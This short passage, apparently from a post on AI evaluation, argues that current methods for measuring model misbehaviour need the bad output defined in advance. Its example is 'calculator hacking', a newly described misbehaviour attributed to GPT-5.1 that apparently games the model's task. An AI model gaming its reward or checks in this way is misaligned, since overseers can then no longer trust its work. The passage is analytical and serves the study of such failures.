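All these methods require someone to specify the bad output first. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and until someone described it, nobody could have calculated its probability for a query or fitted a line to the scores.
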